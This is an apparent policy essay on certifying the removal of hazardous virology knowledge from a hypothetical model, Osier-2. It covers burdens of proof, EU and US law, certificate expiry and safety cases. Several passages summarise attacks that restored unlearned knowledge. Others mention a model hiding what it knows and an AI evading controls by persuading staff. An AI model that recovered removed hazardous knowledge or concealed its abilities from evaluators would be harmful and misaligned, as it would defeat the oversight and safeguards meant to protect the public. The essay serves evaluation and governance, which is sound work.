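Suppose an assessor is 40% sure beforehand that Osier-2 has lost its virology knowledge. All her recovery attempts then fail. She thinks that if the knowledge were still there, the attempts would have had a 50% chance of missing it. The probability that the knowledge is gone rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57%.

| Standard of proof | Pellworth must prove removal | The regulator must prove that knowledge remains |
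|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Pellworth wins | Pellworth wins |
| 75% | Pellworth loses | Pellworth wins |
| 95% | Pellworth loses | Pellworth wins |

At a standard of 95%, whichever side bears the burden of proof loses every case in which the probability of removal is between 5% and 95%. To get above 95%, Pellworth would need attacks with at most a 3.5% chance of missing leftover knowledge.

Osier-2's certificate already puts the burden of proof on Pellworth, since the model passes only if its measured gap to the reference model is at most 1.1 points. If the laboratory instead had to prove that the true gap was over the 5-point limit, Osier-2 would fail only with a measured gap above 5 + 1.645 × 2.4 ≈ 8.9 points. With a measured gap of 4 points, the model would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. Using four times as many questions would move the two cutoffs to 3 and 7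 points, so the burden of proof would affect fewer results, but it would still matter for attacks that nobody tried.

A regulator can set the standard by comparing how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let H be the harm from certifying a model that still has the knowledge, and R the harm from refusing one that lacks it. Certifying does less harm on average than refusing if the probability of removal is above H / (H + R). If the first mistake is 19 times as bad as the second, the standard is 95%, and if it is 999 times as bad, 99.9%. For knowledge that could help cause a pandemic, the standard could be higher than any test can meet. But H includes only the extra harm that the certificate makes possible, so the standard can be lower if the developer has to keep its other safeguards anyway.

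### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no procedure for certifying that a model lacks knowledge, but a developer could use a removal claim in its risk assessment. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. They can follow the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how they do so, but this is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

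Osier-2 would probably not be among them. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training Osier-2, which has 30 billion weights, on 600 billion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²³, roughly a hundredth of that threshold. A model far below the threshold can still contain dangerous knowledge of virology.

If Pellworth's next model crossed the threshold, then before release the company would have to identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. It could use a removal claim as evidence about the risk, or present the removal as a measure that reduces it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* encourages methods that lower biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, which is what targeted unlearning is supposed to do.

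One of the same chapter's opening principles comes close to setting a standard of proof for absence. Under it, providers will often need at least state-of-the-art measures unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with something less advanced. Failed recovery attempts alone could hardly meet that test. Another principle calls for precaution when the scientific data is too poor for a complete assessment. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the provider's safety margin must also account for gaps in its evaluations.

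The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice requires independent outside evaluators, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A provider is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which is risky for a removal claim because a model that merely suppresses its knowledge can score as low on the WMDP benchmark as one whose training data was filtered to exclude that knowledge.

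Providers also report to the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The power to obtain access matters most for removal, because the Commission could try to recover the knowledge itself instead of relying on Pellworth's attempts.

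### American laws and promises

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its public summary for the EU Code and the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. It covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It sorts models into three tiers for weapons risks. A model reaches the second tier when it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A removal claim could support keeping a model in the first tier.

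OpenAI has sometimes put the burden of proof on itself by treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. But the company makes the final decision, which it calls a "holistic judgment", so no outsider applies a fixed standard.

Other American texts mostly differ in who would do the checking. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against injury claims. A removal certificate would fit into such a scheme, but it would shift some of the burden of proof to the injured person, who would have to overcome the certificate. Under AB 1405, another California bill, the state would enrol auditors and take complaints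 about them. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of the three sets a test for whether a model lacks particular knowledge. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a regulator could not use it to hold a company to any standard of proof.

### An insignificant likelihood

European data protection law has a much closer test. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer that trained a model on personal data may want to claim that nobody can get that data back out. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), such a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both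 insignificant.

The national authority judging the claim must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people never meant to have access, is reasonably likely to use. It may expect tougher testing for a published model than for one that only employees can use. The EDPB says that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

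The developer bears the burden of proof. If the authority can't confirm from the documentation that effective measures were in place, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Ideally, the documentation includes any data protection impact assessment and the advice of the company's data protection officer. The table lists other items the EDPB expects, with the nearest equivalents for Osier-2.

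| Expected document | Equivalent for Osier-2 |
|---|---|
| The threat model and risk assessments behind the design | The attacker and budget in the certificate |
| Measures taken for each source of training data, with web addresses | Filtering records, which Pellworth lacks because it didn't filter |
| The ratio of training data to weights, with an analysis of its effect | 20 tokens per weight, which reveals little about any one subject |
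| Reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with results | The registered test plan and all the results |
| Information for companies using the model about the remaining risk | The certificate's exclusions, such as untried attacks |

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain that an "insignificant" likelihood doesn't have to be zero. An assessor can disregard a method of identifying someone if it is impossible, if it requires disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law effectively prevents it. But a method that a company can't carry out itself still counts if the company could easily hire someone who can. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody will be motivated to try, and wants the value of the recovered data weighed against the cost of getting it. By that reasoning, the estimated $56,800 needed to restore a published Osier-2's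 virology knowledge would hardly be disproportionate for a group that wanted a weapon.

The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation are a draft, and the consultation ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). One response, *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), criticises them for not explaining how to judge a test. Brännvall and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to identify someone may only mean that the attempt was weak. They want testers to validate each method on cases where the answer is known and to report its detection limit, the smallest leak it can reliably find.

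In an example from Brännvall and colleagues, a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000. Among 1,000 training records, one flag is then likely even if nothing leaks. By the usual 5% rule, it would take four flags to rule out chance, so the test could miss a leak that affects several people. The law requires the likelihood of a leak to be insignificant for each person. European rules already require makers of medical diagnostic tests to establish a limit of detection, and the researchers propose a similar practice for tests of model leakage.

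The test can be hard to meet even for a developer that has protected its own data. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) concludes that protecting health records during fine-tuning doesn't make the resulting model anonymous, because the underlying model may still reproduce personal data from its original training. Pellworth would have the same difficulty if it filtered its fine-tuning text but started from somebody else's unfiltered model.

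This test would leave a gap if applied to virology. Brännvall and colleagues explain that an inference counts against anonymity only if it relies on the person's data and wouldn't follow from general knowledge. A regulator of hazardous knowledge would have to drop this condition, because a model can infer dangerous methods from ordinary textbooks.

### Inspections as a game

A developer that must prove removal may still cheat if it expects not to be caught. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an auditor and an operator that has to unlearn data users want deleted. The operator chooses the ε of certified removal. A smaller ε means more thorough unlearning but a less accurate model. The auditor chooses how many inspections, m, to pay for. If the operator fails any inspection, it pays a fine and has to unlearn again to a stricter level.

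Each inspection is a hypothesis test that starts from the assumption that the model never used the deleted data. The auditor therefore has the burden of proof, and her false-alarm rate a, usually 5% or less, acts as the standard. If b is her chance of missing an incomplete deletion, certified removal implies that

a + e^ε · b ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · a + b ≥ 1 − δ.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the first inequality that b is at least about e^(−ε), and assume a good auditor achieves this minimum. The chance of catching the operator in m independent inspections is then 1 − e^(−mε).

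The operator weighs lost accuracy against the risk of a fine. The auditor wants more income from fines, net of inspection costs, and a smaller ε. Lin and colleagues prove that exactly one pair of choices exists where neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. The table uses their formulas and calibrated settings, with a fine equal to the cost of 20 inspections.

| Share of data to delete | Operator's ε | Inspections | Chance of catching the operator |
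|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 7.2 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 72% |

As the amount to delete grows, the operator unlearns less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch, so the auditor can inspect less. Lin and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that it fits China's recent move to less frequent audits, but the reduction in inspection shown in the table is only about 3%. Each further increase in fines improves compliance by a smaller amount.

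They also find that the auditor does better, by her own measure, if she announces the number of inspections in advance. But if she cares enough about income from fines, she announces fewer inspections and the operator unlearns less, so a regulator of hazardous knowledge shouldn't count fines as a benefit.

The detection rates look far too optimistic, because the second inequality sets a tighter limit. At ε = 0.14 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, one inspection can catch a dishonest operator at most about 6% of the time, not the 13% assumed in the model. Seven independent inspections would catch him at most 34% of the time, and would wrongly fail an operator who had retrained from scratch 30% of the time. A fine after any failure would therefore punish honest and dishonest operators almost equally often. Repeated tests of one model are also unlikely to be independent. The experiments used only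 a small digit classifier with 7,850 weights.

### Where to put the burden

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. Pellworth knows what it trained Osier-2 on and which checkpoints it kept, while a regulator would have to find out. If unclear evidence favoured Pellworth, the company would gain by keeping poor records and refusing access. Pellworth also profits from the model, while other people would suffer most of the harm if a certificate were wrong.

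However, even an honest developer may be unable to meet the burden of proof. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) observes that retraining from scratch doesn't prove to an outsider that a model has unlearned something, and that there are no agreed criteria for what would. A strict standard would also have excluded every useful unlearned model in Che and colleagues' study. The expense would fall hardest on small companies, since even the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels costs an estimated $300,000 or more.

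A heavy burden of proof could also discourage removal. If Pellworth has to prove a removal claim but can release a model that only has refusal training without proving anything, it may not bother to remove the knowledge. A regulator can avoid this by making developers justify the model's overall risk, whichever safeguards they choose. Refusing a certificate then only means that Pellworth has to rely on other protections, which makes the argument that nobody can prove a negative much weaker.

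The burden of proof can shift from one side to the other. Pellworth could first have to identify its checkpoints, open its training records and pass the agreed tests. Anyone who then claimed that the knowledge remained would have to recover it within the certificate's budget. Pellworth wouldn't have to rule out every imaginable attack, but the challenger would need enough access to the model to try a real one.

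## When a certificate should expire or be withdrawn

If a challenger recovers Osier-2's virology knowledge within the certificate's budget, the certificate was already wrong when the laboratory signed it, because the weights haven't changed since. Earlier claims of removal give some idea of how often to expect this.

### How long removal claims have lasted

Li and colleagues published RMU in March 2024. That July, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi, 2024) described a few days of informal work that recovered much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge. In September, Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge, in one case with only ten training examples (*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, 2024).

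TAR trains a model against simulated attackers so that fine-tuning won't restore the removed knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced it in August 2024 and tested it against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology, some of which partly worked. That December, Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of those attacks five times each, changing only the random seed (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). In the original paper, two of the three had failed completely and the third had raised the WMDP biology score to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the score before unlearning. Che and colleagues' best attack on TAR in 2025 reached only 36%, but that doesn't invalidate the higher scores found in 2024.

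Qi and colleagues also defeated RepNoise, a May 2024 method meant to stop fine-tuning from making a model answer harmful requests. *Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced the method, had already reported a successful attack in an appendix.

LUNAR, an unlearning method published in February 2025, makes a model respond that it doesn't know. *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, an informal test from 2026, applied it to a small model that had learned some invented legal contracts. Further training raised the model's first-try accuracy on questions about the forgotten material from 5% to 60%. Even before that training, the model gave at least one correct answer in 16 tries about 30% of the time.

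Data filtering has lasted longer. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models in August 2025, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues seriously challenged the approach in October 2026, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They point out that networks with different weights can give exactly the same answers. A network that multiplies two weights to get 6 can store them as 2 and 3, or as 12 and 0.5. Raising the second weight by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the product in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so the two versions can learn at different speeds.

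Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model in an equivalent form and fine-tuned it for 293 steps. It then scored 54% on questions it hadn't trained on, compared with 45% for the filtered model as released and 60% for the unfiltered one. Rewriting closed about three-fifths of the gap. They suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance to fine-tuning, but three runs of each model are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Their formula for the effect also covers only the simplest training method.

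A developer could also use rewriting for the opposite purpose, to make a model look resistant without removing anything. After rewriting, the unfiltered model took 225 steps to reach 60% on its training questions, up from 125. The filtered model as released took 150. Rosati and colleagues also construct a simple model that contains no information about the answers but learns them in one step, so proving that knowledge is absent doesn't guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it.

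The newest claims rest on their developers' own tests. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes MCU, which changes the parts of a model's activations that retraining rarely restores. Adding MCU to RMU made almost no difference to the WMDP cybersecurity score after an attack, which was 53.9% with MCU and 54.6% without. Combining MCU with two other techniques held the score to 31.6%. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a biology score that stayed at about 26% under an attack that raised an NPO model's score from 26% to 51%.

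| Method | Published | First outside report against it | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | March 2024 | July 2024, Arditi | 4 months | Much of the knowledge recovered |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | December 2024, Qi and colleagues | 7 months | Harmful answers restored |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024, Qi and colleagues | 4 months | Most of the lost score regained |
| LUNAR | February 2025 | 2026, *Red teaming LLM unlearning* | At least 11 months | Over half of the answers recovered |
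| Data filtering | August 2025 | October 2026, Rosati and colleagues | 14 months | Challenged, not undone |
| MCU | May 2026 | None known | 6 months so far | |
| Immunization | November 2026 | None known | | |
| DETER, from Glarou and Jaggi | November 2026 | None known | | |

Together, these methods had about 46 months of exposure and five adverse reports, or one report every nine months. At a constant rate, a new claim would have a 27% chance of lasting a year. The 95% range is 5% to 66%, which is too narrow because the calculation assumes the five reports are independent, but two come from the same paper.

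The sample is also selective. Researchers prefer to attack well-known methods, and failed attacks are seldom published, so the table probably leaves out methods that held up. The intervals mostly measure how long it took before somebody tried to attack each method. The record is good evidence that developers' own tests miss weaknesses, but it can't show whether twelve months is the right period for Osier-2.

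### Reasons to review a certificate

A fixed expiry date ensures that somebody reviews the evidence again even if nothing seems to have happened. Some events should prompt an earlier review.

| Event | Example for Osier-2 | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|---|
| New attack | Someone recovers knowledge from a model unlearned in the same way | Run the attack on Osier-2 and the reference model |
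| Cheaper recovery | Computing prices fall, or someone publishes suitable training text | Recalculate the cost against the budget |
| Changed model | Pellworth compresses or fine-tunes it | Test the new version before customers use it |
| New tools | Pellworth adds web search | Test the model and the tool together |
| New view of what is hazardous | Virologists find that a routine technique makes a virus more dangerous | Write questions on the technique and test for it |

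A new attack can be simple. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known methods that need no fine-tuning to attack models hardened against fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The attacks elicited harmful answers, not knowledge that had been removed, but a removal test could also miss simple attacks.

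A higher score after an attack doesn't always mean that removed knowledge has returned. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, a relearning attack raised one model's score on the removed subject by 16.5 percentage points, but it also raised the model's score on general questions from 26% to 55%. The unlearning had badly damaged the model, and the attack partly repaired it.

The laboratory can predict some price changes. Suppose the cheapest successful attack on Osier-2 costs $14,000 in computing, and the certificate's limit is $10,000. If computing prices halve every two years, the attack will fall within the limit after about a year, so the laboratory could print that date on the certificate as the expiry date.

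A changed model may need a review even if the change looks harmless. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training on public medical articles could make an unlearned model produce harmful output again. A rewritten file like the one Rosati and colleagues made would give the same answers as before, but it would have a new hash and might be easier to attack.

When experts change their view of what is hazardous, an old certificate can remain accurate but cover too little. In 2021 the US government added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses to its list of controlled agents. If something similar happened after Osier-2 was certified, the laboratory would need to add questions, but it would have no reason to declare the earlier results false.

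### Security products and broken algorithms

Cryptographic products have the same problem, because a new attack can defeat a device that hasn't changed. American federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information need products validated under the FIPS 140 standard. A certificate under the current version, FIPS 140-3, normally lasts five years and then moves to a historical list. Agencies shouldn't buy a product on that list for new systems, but they can keep using one they already have if they judge the risk acceptable. If NIST revokes a certificate, nobody may cite it as proof of compliance. NIST's transition plan called for moving all remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to the historical list in September 2026, whether or not anyone had found a fault in the products.

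Common Criteria, an international scheme for products such as smart cards, also normally archives certificates after five years. A manufacturer can ask for a reassessment, in which a laboratory tests the unchanged product against current attacks.

NIST phases out weak algorithms over years. Researchers published a serious weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and in 2017 another team produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. NIST has told agencies to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030. Removal claims have failed with much less warning. The first outside report against RMU showed that much of the knowledge could be recovered. A five-year term would therefore be far too long for Osier-2's certificate.

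Certified products also sometimes fail suddenly. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in security chips made by Infineon, some of which had Common Criteria certificates. Estonia, which had issued about 760,000 identity cards with the affected chips, suspended the cards' digital certificates that November and let people update them online. The suspension worked because online services check whether a card's certificate is still valid. Downloaded copies of a model can run without such a check, so withdrawing the model's certificate would not stop them from running.

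### Conditions that end a certificate

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. These conditions include the model's version, its safety settings and how the company provides it. The certificate should also define which changes require a new review. Brundage and colleagues would examine slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, review new releases and incidents as they occur, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger recertification.

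Software can check that Pellworth still serves the certified weights with the certified tools, but the laboratory has to follow new research and keep testing to find out whether somebody has found a better attack. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared toolkit for testing models against tampering, with its own versions of seven defences, including TAR. The laboratory could add each new attack to a similar collection and run it on every certified model. Running 30 attacks on Osier-2 with five random seeds each would cost $27,000, at $180 of computing per run.

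Safety cases can have similar conditions. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts a system from self-driving cars that links each claim in a safety case to measurements. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system flags the claims that depend on it and people revise them. For Osier-2, the measurement could be the largest gap between it and the reference model under any attack so far.

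The EU's code of practice requires a provider to update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Examples include further training, new tools, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If the provider changes the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and tools haven't changed. That exception is a poor fit for removal claims, because RMU and TAR failed without any change to the models. The provider must still respond to better evaluation methods, but it is the first to judge whether they give it grounds for an update.

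### Withdrawal for a hosted model

Osier-2's certificate dates from March 2027. Suppose that on 6 September a researcher privately reports an attack that costs $3,000 and raises the model's score to 20 points above the reference model's. The laboratory runs the attack five times on both models and confirms the result on 10 September.

That day the laboratory marks the certificate as suspended, and Pellworth turns off fine-tuning and blocks questions about virology. Pellworth can't go back to the previous version the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because the checkpoint from before the unlearning still has all the knowledge. It could use its much smaller reference model instead, but that would be far less useful.

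Pellworth then has to search its records for similar fine-tuning jobs, and for customers who asked about virology afterwards, to find out whether anyone used the attack during the previous six months. The laboratory should backdate the withdrawal to March, so that anyone who relied on the certificate knows to check the whole period. Certificates for versions made from Osier-2 need review too. If Pellworth repairs the model, the laboratory tests the new weights with new questions before issuing another certificate.

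Suspending a certificate should require less evidence than withdrawing it, because Pellworth would lose a few days of business from a mistaken suspension, while a late one could let attackers use a known method. The researcher can help by waiting to publish until Pellworth has fixed the weakness.

### Withdrawal for published weights

If Pellworth had published Osier-2's weights, withdrawing the certificate would not make the downloaded copies any safer. Waiting to announce the attack would gain little, because Pellworth can't repair other people's copies, but an announcement would tell attackers which model to download.

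The announcement still has some uses. Websites can stop distributing the model, and companies that built products on it can switch to another. Pellworth can no longer cite the certificate to a regulator or a court. The announcement also triggers a review of other certificates that depend on the same unlearning method, which may prevent another bad release.

Somebody has to pay for the tests that lead to a withdrawal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that developers of open models thoroughly test how dangerous their models become once someone removes the safeguards. Pellworth may also lose interest in Osier-2 after its next release. A regulator could require that, before publishing the weights, Pellworth set aside money for later tests.

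The certifier could also limit the certificate to what happened in the tests. Qi and colleagues compare this with the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. That statement remains true even if a better drill later makes the safe less secure. A certificate worded this way would rarely need to be withdrawn, but readers could easily mistake an old result for current protection.

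Published weights should have to meet a higher standard before release because withdrawing their certificate achieves so little. In the hosted example, Pellworth needed four days to respond. If people go on using published weights for five years after a successful attack, the danger lasts about 450 times as long. If the standard of proof for the hosted model is 95% and the harm from a wrong certificate grows in proportion to time, the standard for published weights would be 99.99%, which no set of recovery attempts could support.

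A larger margin in the recovery cost helps against falling prices, but it helps little against a discovery like Łucki and colleagues' that ten training examples were enough to recover removed knowledge.

Pellworth could instead offer Osier-2 only as an online service for a year while paying outside teams to attack the weights under supervision. Going by the intervals in the table, a year would have been long enough to expose RMU, RepNoise and TAR, and possibly LUNAR, but the challenge to data filtering would have come two months after that. The teams would need access to the weights because the attacks on the first four methods used it. The delay would make the model less useful to the people waiting for it.

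## How much weight a removal claim can carry in a safety case

Even if Osier-2 survived a year of supervised attacks, Pellworth would still have to explain why publishing it is safe. Whether anybody gets hurt also depends on who can use the model, what else they can find and what would stop them. A safety case combines all of this in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

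### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

The argument from the test results to the conclusion is usually the weakest part of a removal claim. Anyone with access can check that Osier-2 failed 400 questions. But those failures don't show that Osier-2 is unable to help make a virus more dangerous unless every model that fails those questions would be unable to help.

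Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use the term "substitution" for this kind of step, in which a developer supports a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. The developer must also argue that the two are similar enough. Osier-2's case would substitute 400 questions for a whole subject, the laboratory's attackers for real ones, and the tested weights file for the service that customers use. Hashes and proofs can support only the last substitution. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to include the main objections, or "defeaters", in the case.

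### Inability and control

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four kinds, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. One can argue that the diamond is secure because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service says it is secure (deference).

Clymer and colleagues classify data filtering and unlearning as control arguments, although removal resembles an inability argument. The developer erases dangerous facts, keeps checking whether the model has relearned them, and erases them again if it has. They rate the argument as moderate in one place and as weak to moderate in another, because an AI system trying to evade its controls may not need specialised knowledge. It could persuade a member of staff to help. This weakness matters less if the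 danger is a person trying to get virology knowledge from the model.

Control arguments assume that the developer has secured the weights, so a developer who publishes them can't use one. That developer would have to use removal to support an inability argument, which must hold even with every restriction gone. Clymer and colleagues' inability argument has six premises. In it, a "red team" is a group of testers who play the attacker, and "proxy tasks" are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

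| Premise | Support from removal evidence |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified ways to cause harm with the unrestricted model | None; somebody has to do this before deciding what to remove |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't help with any of those ways | None; removal doesn't show that the harm requires the removed knowledge |
| The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning | Some, up to a stated training budget |
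| Fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it | Some, if filtering records show that the model never saw the material |
| The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use | Little; users can add new text, tools and training |
| The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm | None |

To test the third premise, Clymer and colleagues would fine-tune the model on examples of people doing the tasks, which may teach it the knowledge. This training is a problem for a removal certificate but not for an inability argument, because an attacker could do the same. So a filtered model that learns virology from a few hundred million tokens could deserve its certificate and still fail the inability test. An inability argument can also succeed without removal. Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although nobody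 removed dangerous knowledge from it.

Testing a model on easier versions of a task can provide a margin of safety, because a model that fails them is probably far from managing the hard version. This reasoning works for a model that is weak in general. But a strong model that has had its knowledge of one subject removed might fail the easy questions and then answer the hard ones after reading a single paper.

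### From hacking to biology

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for the claim that a model can't significantly help with cyberattacks. They divide attacks into familiar and new kinds. For the familiar kinds, experts write risk models that specify an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the AI must not enable him to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers then choose hacking exercises as proxy tasks, set pass marks and run the model on the exercises. They also have to argue that they got the best performance out of the model.

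The table adapts these steps to biology.

| Step | Biology version | Support from removal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | A biology student wants to make a known virus more transmissible | None |
| New kinds of attack | Someone uses a method that no expert has foreseen | Little, since nobody knew to remove it |
| Proxy tasks and pass marks | Questions and planning exercises, marked against students with a search engine | None |
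| Test result | The model scores below the pass mark | Some; it helps explain the low score |
| Thorough testing | Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning don't raise the score | Some, from filtering records; little from unlearning records |
| No deliberate underperformance | The model isn't concealing what it knows | The same |

Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly. Removal makes this objection more serious, because Pellworth knows exactly which topics it removed. It could easily propose proxy tasks that depend on those topics and leave out routes to the same harm that don't depend on them.

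Another objection is that some attackers, especially governments, may have better fine-tuning data than the evaluators. Goemans and colleagues suggest stricter capability thresholds to allow for this. They rely on monitoring and emergency shutdown to handle new kinds of attack, so open models have no protection against them.

### A short case for Osier-3

Suppose Pellworth filters the training data for Osier-2's successor, Osier-3, and offers the model only as an online service, without web search or fine-tuning. The main claim of its safety case is that Osier-3 doesn't significantly help someone without virology training to make a virus more dangerous. That claim rests on five smaller ones, listed here with the evidence for each and the most serious objection to it.

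| Claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experts have identified the easiest ways the model could help | Independent virologists reviewed the list | Some methods may be secret or undiscovered |
| 2. The training data contained very little practical knowledge of the subject | The filter caught all 300 planted documents, and the hashes match the training log | Some 600 hazardous documents could remain, perhaps of kinds that nobody planted |
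| 3. The model can't work out the missing knowledge | It scores below biology students with a search engine, even after fine-tuning by the laboratory | An attacker might have better training text |
| 4. Novices do no better with the model than without it | Thirty students with Osier-3 and 30 without it did equally well on a harmless laboratory task | The groups are small, and students may be less determined than attackers |
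| 5. The first four claims will stay true while the model is in service | Pellworth checks the hash and retests after new attacks | Users can paste in papers, and someone could steal the weights |

The student experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. If 20% of novices could do the task unaided and 40% could do it with Osier-3, an experiment of this size would find no statistically significant difference about 60% of the time.

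Goemans and colleagues treat claims as simply true or false, but suggest that future cases could assign probabilities to them. If each claim is 95% likely to hold and their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a model's period of use. To meet that limit, if Osier-3 is harmless when all five claims hold, the chance of a catastrophe when at least one fails would have to be below about 0.44%. Pellworth might be able to support that figure, because few people try to make these weapons and most would probably fail in the laboratory. But much of the case would then depend on attackers being rare and incompetent instead of on the filter. Goemans and colleagues prefer a qualitative limit on risk because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one.

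### Safety from testing or from design

Feakins and colleagues object that most published AI safety cases treat a system as safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers also test their products, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but they rely on careful decisions throughout development. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to run from the start of development until the system is retired. They think a case should cover, for example, the decision to change a model's original training to limit its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

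By this standard, the filtering record behind claim 2 deserves at least as much attention as the test results behind claims 3 and 4. Pellworth would also have to explain in Osier-2's safety case why it trained the model on unfiltered text and relied on unlearning afterwards.

Feakins and colleagues also fault Goemans and colleagues' template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument. Claim 5 for Osier-3 has a similar gap, because a retesting policy shows that Pellworth has a procedure but not that it would work before somebody used a new attack.

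The comparison with aerospace has limits. An engineer can calculate how well a thicker fan blade will withstand a bird strike, but as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out, developers discover what AI models can do only after training them. The filtering record therefore can't replace the tests.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against each safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. An opposing report would still be useful for a removal claim, because the developer has little reason to keep looking for leftover knowledge once its own tests have gone well.

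### When two safeguards fail together

Osier-3's service could also have a misuse filter, a program that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Suppose a determined attacker has a 10% chance of defeating the removal and a 10% chance of defeating the misuse filter. If these failures are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1%.

Some causes can defeat both safeguards at once. Let p be each safeguard's chance of failure and β the share of those failures that come from a shared cause. A common approximation in reliability engineering is

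P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

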